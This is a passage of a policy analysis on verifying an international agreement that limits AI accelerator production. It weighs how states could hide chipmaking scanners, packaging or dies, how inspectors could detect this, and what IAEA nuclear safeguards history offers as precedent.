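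Packaging plants that handle accelerators already get medium-tier visits under the inspection grid. Inspectors there could ask where each batch of large dies came from, and if the answer was a car-chip fab, that fab would move up a tier. A careful violator would use an undeclared packaging plant, which is much easier to hide than a fab. The electricity needed to run the chips is harder to hide. A load of hundreds of megawatts needs its own connection to the power grid, so power company records would be most useful here. A violator could split the chips among many sites or mix them into ordinary data centres, but the connections between the chips would be slower.

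Electricity records would be much less useful for detecting cheating inside a declared fab. An EUV scanner draws on the order of a megawatt and an immersion scanner far less, while a large fab can use more than 100 megawatts. Normal variation in the fab's electricity use would hide one additional scanner.

A fab with only dry tools would be a worse choice still, since its weaker chips would need even more memory, packaging and electricity.

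### Tools that nobody declared

All the checks described so far start from a list of machines, so they would miss a scanner that was never on it. As long as ASML sells every EUV scanner and nearly every immersion scanner, its delivery records provide most of the list. China is trying to end its dependence on ASML, and has progressed much further with some classes of tool than with others.

China already has its own supplier for the oldest classes of tool. SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, says in Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* that its i-line and KrF scanners have processed more than ten million wafers on production lines. The figure is the company's own, published in a state-aligned newspaper. If it is roughly right, declarations of older tools in China will include machines that no foreign maker can confirm.

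Immersion scanners need the closest attention. In July 2026 Reuters, citing one unnamed person, reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun mass-producing them (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*). The same person said that the machine needed more testing and remained far behind ASML's. The Information, a technology news site, had reported a plan to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Three days after the Reuters report, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that the programme had reached fab validation, in which a chipmaker tests whether a tool is fit for production.

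It is unclear how soon Chinese immersion scanners could make advanced chips. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 for the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm. That date is hard to reconcile with the report that SMIC has been trying a Chinese immersion scanner on 7 nm work, unless "viable" means good enough for a chipmaker to choose it over an ASML machine. JP Morgan analysts similarly distinguish between having a handful of tools and having tools fit for high-volume manufacturing, which must maintain their yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

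But a scanner could be useful to a violator even if it weren't good enough to sell. A Chinese immersion scanner with only a quarter of the output that the timetable assumes for an ASML one would support about 28,000 H100-equivalents a year, so four of them would make a significant quantity in ten and a half months. If Aishengna did build 20 in 2027, a register that missed one in five would miss four.

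China's EUV programme is further from production. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported in December that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished building a prototype early that year. Asia Times describes it as operational but not yet producing working chips. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though 2030 looks more realistic. A *Global Times* commentary mocked the Reuters report but did not dispute that the prototype existed.

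Public signs of progress since then have been modest. In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source at an industry fair in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that it has an output of 15 watts and that the company expects to need three to five years to commercialise it. A light source is one component of a scanner, and nobody outside the company appears to have verified the output. World Journal's *打破壟斷？中國國產EUV光源樣機現身 但落實應用還早* reports that SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker also working on EUV, brought at most a small model to a chip fair in Shenzhen.

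South Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, says a Chinese ArF machine caused excitement a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. He and a colleague think China's announcements of EUV progress are meant partly to attract funding and partly to press the US to lift its restrictions.

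Here too, a machine too slow to be commercially viable could matter to inspectors. A scanner's speed depends heavily on the power of its light source, which is several hundred watts in ASML's scanners. With 15 watts, a scanner otherwise as good as ASML's might expose ten wafers an hour instead of 230. If it ran half the time and each wafer needed 20 exposures, it could still finish about 2,200 wafers a year. At a 50% yield, that would be 66,000 H100-class dies, or two-thirds of a significant quantity. China has not shown a scanner that could do this, and the optics and mechanics are at least as hard to build as the light source. But inspectors would start too late if they waited for evidence of a commercial product.

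Building undeclared tools is by far the slowest and most expensive way to cheat, taking years and, for EUV, thousands of engineers. It is also the least visible to inspectors, because the early work happens in laboratories that are not on any list. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its work. Journalists first named it as a maker of immersion scanners almost three years after it was founded in August 2023. The Shenzhen prototype stayed out of the press for most of a year, although its builders included former ASML engineers who worked under false names, as Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) noted.

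People talked in both cases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways of checking an agreement, which governments could set up with little preparation. The paper is about AI data centres, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a programme that needs thousands of engineers. Its main caveat is that success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, so violations would be harder to detect in a project under strict state secrecy.

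Suppliers' records offer a check that doesn't depend on informants. Every exposure needs a fresh coat of photoresist, and James reports that Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the resist for immersion tools. Foreign makers could report their deliveries to the inspectorate. An undeclared immersion scanner running half the time would use 1.2 million coats of resist a year. That is well under 1% of what several hundred Chinese scanners would use together, so it wouldn't show up in a national total, and the reports would have to list deliveries by plant. The check would weaken as Chinese resist makers improved, and a buyer could still divert some resist from a declared fab.

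If foreign suppliers stopped dealing with China altogether, inspectors would lose these records. According to IO+, critics of the MATCH Act say that if ASML had to stop maintaining its machines in China, chipmakers there might take them apart and copy them. Inspectors would then have to find more unfamiliar tools using fewer foreign records.

### Would equal treatment close the gaps?

Even with all these countermeasures, a violator would still have two good options. One is to make 28 nm accelerators in an ordinary immersion fab and package them in secret, which inspectors would probably have to detect through electricity use or a tip. The other is to run undeclared immersion scanners. Random visits could find scanners in a declared older plant, but only resist deliveries, intelligence or an informant could reveal them in an undeclared building.

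With the graded scheme's 5,640 person-days, a uniform regime could visit each of the 530 fabs about twice a year. The table compares how much a violator could start before the next visit, using the same illustrative figures as the timetable:

| Violation | Uniform regime | Graded regime |
|---|---|---|
| Ten EUV scanners, all misused | 7.5 million H100-equivalents, half of them finished | 1.3 million, none finished |
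| Ten immersion scanners, all misused | 570,000, half finished | 284,000, almost none finished |
| One immersion scanner hidden in an older plant | 57,000, half finished | 114,000 a year, with a 5% chance of a visit each year |

Equal treatment does better than the graded regime only in the last row, where it would find the hidden scanner within six months and the graded regime would probably miss it for years. But equal treatment would do far worse with EUV fabs, because one could finish millions of H100-equivalents between inspections. A violator who could choose would therefore prefer equal treatment.

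The graded regime could also provide the missing protection with little extra inspection by visiting all 400 older plants once a year. At two person-days each, these visits would take 800 person-days instead of 40 and raise the total by about 13%, to 6,400. Inspectors would then have a chance to find a hidden scanner every year. However, all 400 plants would have to admit inspectors annually, which the light tier was partly meant to avoid. An inspectorate might start with the random sample and move to yearly visits in any country where undeclared scanners became a realistic concern.

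Inspectors would visit only buildings on the list under either regime, and spreading the visits evenly would not make a 28 nm accelerator any easier to recognise on the wafer.

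## Should the level depend on the country as well as the tool?

An inspectorate that works from a list of declared machines depends on each government to declare them all. Until 1991, the IAEA based the amount of inspection in each country on the nuclear material and plants the country had declared. Much of the effort therefore went to countries with large civil programmes, such as Japan, West Germany and Canada, while Iraq, which declared little, received few visits. After the Gulf War that year, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running an extensive secret weapons programme. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), part of the programme was close to the research sites the IAEA was already inspecting.

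More visits to Iraq's declared sites might not have helped, because inspectors went there to check declared material. In *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, Hibbs (2014) points out that the IAEA did not originally design safeguards to find undeclared programmes. He lists Egypt, Iran, North Korea, South Korea and Syria as other countries where undeclared activities have challenged the agency since the 1990s. A country factor for scanners that only added visits to declared fabs would have the same weakness.

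### How the IAEA changed its approach

In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed the agency's right to make sure that all of a country's nuclear material was under safeguards, including undeclared material. According to a 1997 IAEA article, some governments disliked the idea because they thought inspectors should verify declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions".

A set of reforms called Programme 93+2 followed. NTI's *Principles and Recommendations for Implementation of the IAEA Safeguards System* suggests that the most important of these reforms was state evaluation, in which IAEA staff look at a country as a whole. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave them more information for these evaluations. Besides the equipment reports described earlier, it covers a country's nuclear industry from uranium mines to waste and gives inspectors access to more places.

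The IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use if the country has the protocol in force and the agency finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared nuclear activity. It calls this the broader conclusion and reviews it every year. In 2024, 75 of the 137 countries with both comprehensive safeguards and the protocol had the broader conclusion, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

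A country with the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, which reduce routine inspection. For example, the IAEA can extend the timeliness goal for spent reactor fuel from three months to a year. Extracting plutonium from stolen fuel would still require a reprocessing plant, and inspectors have good reason to think the country has no secret one.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives some idea of the saving:

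| Countries with comprehensive safeguards | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|
| 53 under integrated safeguards | 75% | about 50% |
| 54 with the Additional Protocol but no broader conclusion | about 2% | about 8% |
| 55 without the Additional Protocol | 2% | more than 20% |

For the same amount of material, the IAEA spent at least 15 times as much in countries without the protocol as in those under integrated safeguards. This ratio overstates the effect of integrated safeguards, because large programmes cost less to inspect per tonne and the countries without the protocol included Iran, whose enrichment plants need close attention.

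Inspection days per plant make for a fairer comparison. FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran, reproduces the IAEA's totals. Dividing them by the number of plants evaluated or inspected gives:

| Type of plant | Year | Person-days per plant, integrated safeguards | Person-days per plant, no Additional Protocol |
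|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 2010 | 9 | 32 |
| Power reactors | 2015 | 7 | 28 |
| Enrichment plants | 2010 | 56 | 54 |
| Enrichment plants | 2015 | 113 | 155 |

The two groups of reactors received about four inspections each in 2010, but an average inspection took 2.4 person-days under integrated safeguards and 8 in countries without the protocol. Only eight reactors were in the second group, so their design may account for some of the gap.

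Enrichment plants got no such reduction in 2010 and a much smaller one in 2015. The IAEA was willing to relax inspections at reactors, where a violator would still need other plants to make a weapon, but much less willing to do so at plants that could make weapon material themselves. A fab with advanced scanners is more like an enrichment plant than a reactor.

### The State-level approach and its critics

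The IAEA then extended the idea of treating a country as a whole into what it has called the State-level concept since 2004. Each country gets its own inspection plan, called a State-level approach. For countries with comprehensive safeguards, the plan starts with an acquisition path analysis, which examines the technically plausible ways the country could obtain material for a weapon.

The IAEA's 2014 document gives the example of a country with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. One path to plutonium would be to divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret site, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract the plutonium at another secret site. Inspectors would then have four objectives, one for detecting each step.

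Analysts rank the objectives by what the country is technically able to do, how close the material is to a weapon, how well inspectors can detect the step, and how many paths include that step. They do not judge whether the country wants a weapon. The ranking helps set how often and how thoroughly inspectors check.

The IAEA also considers six "State-specific factors":

1. the country's type of safeguards agreement, and what the IAEA has concluded about it
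2. its nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
3. the technical capabilities of its nuclear accounting authority
4. whether the IAEA can use measures such as unannounced inspections there
5. how well it cooperates
6. the IAEA's past experience of inspecting it

In 2012 the IAEA's member states asked for a report on the concept, and they had many more questions after receiving it in 2013. Hibbs reports that governments wanted to know which countries the plans would apply to, whether the agency could check all the information it collected, and whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for everyone else.

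Russia was the most persistent critic. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, argued that the older rules were hard to politicise because they set the checks in advance by type of plant and amount of material, regardless of a country's alliances. He feared that tailored plans could be used to pressure some countries and reward others for loyalty. He considered the factors for cooperation and past experience subjective, and thought "related technical capabilities" could mean almost anything.

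He also objected to the use of intelligence from other governments. He wanted the IAEA to accept such information only if a country supplied it openly, and to defend it before the board. Hibbs calls Russia's questions good but points out that Russia had itself given the agency information about South Africa in the early 1990s and Iraq in 2002.

Others worried that the dispute would weaken the IAEA. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood (2014) warned that some governments were now challenging the agency's authority to look for undeclared material at all.

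In its August 2014 reply, the IAEA promised that the plans would create no new rights or obligations and said that the list of six factors was complete. It also said that countries with the same type of agreement would go through the same procedures, that a committee would review each new plan, and that the aim was not to shift inspections from one group of countries to another. In September the member states agreed by consensus that a country must also consent to the practical arrangements for inspections on its territory.

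Cooley and Moran later looked for a way to assess the factors consistently in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*. They concluded that nobody could meaningfully quantify the factors as a whole, although some elements could have performance indicators. This supports part of Russia's complaint, because a promise to be objective is harder to check when the final assessment depends on expert judgement.

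The IAEA went ahead anyway. Hiroshima for Peace reports that by June 2022 the agency had approved plans for 133 countries with comprehensive safeguards, including 26 without the Additional Protocol. The IAEA was still refining its path analysis in 2023. Russia has not changed its position. *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, delivered at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calls the plans "merely an experiment" until the board receives a full report and decides on them.

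FDD makes a different criticism, that outsiders can no longer see whether inspections achieve their goals. The IAEA's annual report for 2000 showed how often inspectors met their quantity and timeliness goals at each type of plant. They fully met the quantity goal at 158 of 182 power reactors and six of nine enrichment plants. The 2010 report merged the two goals into one figure, and the 2015 report gave no figure. FDD attributes part of the change to the move away from fixed criteria.

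A missed goal is not evidence of cheating, as FDD acknowledges. But without these figures, readers of the 2015 report could see how many days inspectors had spent at reactors, not whether that was enough. An inspectorate for scanners could avoid this problem by publishing the share of visits in each tier that took place on time and included every planned check, without naming any fabs.

### Where the burden would fall

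Grading by tool would burden Taiwan, South Korea and the United States most, because they have most of the world's EUV fabs. China has no declared EUV tools, so its most important fabs rely on immersion. The table divides the earlier model's invented totals of 30 EUV fabs and 100 immersion fabs among countries. The split is also a guess, meant only to show how the rules work.

| Place | EUV fabs | Immersion fabs | Person-days, tool only | Person-days, tool and fab |
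|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12 | 15 | 1,740 | 2,140 |
| South Korea | 9 | 10 | 1,280 | 1,480 |
| United States | 5 | 15 | 900 | 1,100 |
| China | 0 | 40 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Elsewhere | 4 | 20 | 880 | 1,080 |

In the last column, a site moves up a tier if it can make parts of an accelerator. Twenty immersion fabs are assumed to qualify: ten in China, four in Taiwan and two in each of the other places.

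Taiwan, South Korea and the United States together get 70% of the inspection under the tool-only rule and 62% when the rule also considers the fab. China's share rises from 14% to 24%. A rule that considers what each fab can make therefore already produces much of the difference that governments might want from a country factor.

The nuclear precedent is weakest for China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. Both are recognised nuclear powers, and the IAEA inspects only selected plants there because, unlike countries such as Japan, they have not accepted safeguards on all of their nuclear material.

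Taiwan would bear the heaviest inspection burden and might not have a vote. The IAEA inspects there too, but in its documents it counts states and then lists "Taiwan, China" separately. China would probably insist on similar wording in a chip agreement, and Taiwan could fairly ask why it should open its most valuable factories under rules it had no part in writing.

### Three possible rules

Setting the level by tool alone is closest to the system Berdennikov defended. The same scanner gets the same treatment everywhere, and an owner can work out in advance how many visits to expect. Taiwan and South Korea could object that they are being penalized for their success, since their fabs would face monthly visits while a Chinese fab making 7 nm accelerators with immersion tools faced quarterly ones. The United States would probably make the same objection. China would have the least reason to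 complain, although it might resent inspection of tools it can no longer freely buy.

The best argument for letting the inspection level depend on the country is that some countries could hide scanners more easily than others. For example, a country that makes its own scanners may control both the makers' and the owners' records. Establishing whether a country makes scanners does not require judging its government's intentions.

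If applied consistently, this factor would also single out the Netherlands and Japan, where ASML, Nikon and Canon build scanners. Both countries would probably object, but a formula that counted only Chinese manufacturers would confirm China's suspicion that the purpose was to target it. Alliances would also be a poor guide. Scientists in South Korea, an American ally, carried out undeclared uranium enrichment experiments, yet the country was under integrated safeguards by 2014.

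China would object most strongly to the use of intelligence from rivals. American officials have said they have evidence that parts for EUV machines reached China, but they have refused to show it. Under Berdennikov's rule, inspectors could not use that claim. But if they ignored every confidential tip, they might lose their only lead to an undeclared building. One compromise would let a tip justify a question or a visit, but never a change of tier or a finding of violation.

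Inspectors could also do less in countries with good records, as they do under integrated safeguards, but visiting scanners less often would be risky. If inspectors visited EUV fabs every two months instead of monthly, the unfinished work that a fab with ten misused scanners could build up between visits would double to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. It would be safer to keep the monthly visits and halve each one to five person-days. This would save as much inspection time as halving the number of visits, 1,800 person-days a year across the 30 EUV fabs, but data sent automatically from the scanners would have to replace some of the checks.

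Inspectors could give shorter visits to companies with reliable records, wherever their fabs are. TSMC, for example, has fabs in Taiwan, the United States and Japan, and Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips in both South Korea and China. Inspectors could measure reliability by how often exposure logs match pulse counts, or by how many days a company takes to answer a question. Both are easier to check than a government's overall cooperation.

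But a company's good record is weak evidence of what it would do under orders from its government. Cooley and Moran say inspectors must assume that a state's nuclear authority would be complicit in any diversion by the state. The same caution should apply to a fab that the government owns or can direct. Companies can also escape a bad record by reorganising. A new firm in Huawei's alleged network would have no bad record, so new operators should not start with reduced inspection.

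SMIC could object that Chinese secrecy rules would stop it from sharing data that foreign companies can provide, so it would face longer visits for reasons outside its control. American officials could object to lighter inspection of a company they have put on the Entity List. An operator factor would be easier to accept if it affected only the length of visits, not their frequency or the fab's tier.

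### A path analysis for a country with only immersion tools

Path analysis can take account of the country without rating its trustworthiness. For example, analysts could examine how a hypothetical country with declared immersion fabs, memory fabs and packaging plants but no EUV could secretly obtain 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power.

At 7 nm, that would take about 317,000 chips similar to Nvidia's A100. The country would need logic dies, memory, packaging and a site with enough electricity. It could get the logic dies in several ways:

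| Source of logic dies | Time to first dies | What inspectors could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a declared immersion fab | about 3 months | accelerator masks, or 7 nm wafers in a mature fab |
| Declared scanners moved to a secret fab | about 6 months | missing scanners at the quarterly count |
| Secret fab with undeclared domestic scanners | years, if the scanners and fab don't exist yet | photoresist deliveries, or reports from staff |
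| Dies bought secretly from a fab abroad | weeks, if the fab already makes them | dies missing from the foreign fab's accounts |

The last path is the fastest, and inspectors would detect it mainly in other countries. As a partial precedent, most of the logic dies in Huawei's 2025 accelerators reportedly came from TSMC. Carefully counting dies at Taiwan's fabs would therefore help to detect violations in a country without EUV. This partly answers Taiwan's complaint about its burden, although it doesn't reduce that burden.

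All four paths then need memory. An A100 has five working stacks of eight memory dies each, so 317,000 chips would need about 12.7 million memory dies. At roughly 600 dies per wafer, that is 21,000 memory wafers before losses, compared with about 26,000 logic wafers. Memory is also harder to hide than packaging, because it comes from a large fab. Inspectors could compare the number of HBM stacks leaving each memory fab with the number of accelerators the country declares. HBM stockpiled before the agreement would weaken this check.

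Packaging is also common to all four paths. By the IAEA's criteria, both steps should therefore rank high, along with misuse of the declared fabs, which is the fastest path inside the country. The grid already puts HBM fabs in the heavy tier, but it puts packaging plants only in the medium tier, with quarterly visits. Packaging takes a few weeks, so a whole batch could pass through between visits. If the country had ten such plants and each visit took five person-days, monthly visits would raise the inspection effort from 200 to 600 person-days a year.

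At 400 watts each, the chips would draw about 127 megawatts before cooling, so inspectors should also ask for records of large new grid connections.

In Taiwan, the main path would instead be misuse of declared EUV fabs, which takes about three months and needs no secret scanner. ASML's records should account for every EUV machine there, so inspectors could spend nearly all their time in declared fabs. In the country with only immersion tools, inspectors would still visit declared fabs as often as the grid required, but they would also need time to trace photoresist, memory and undeclared machines.
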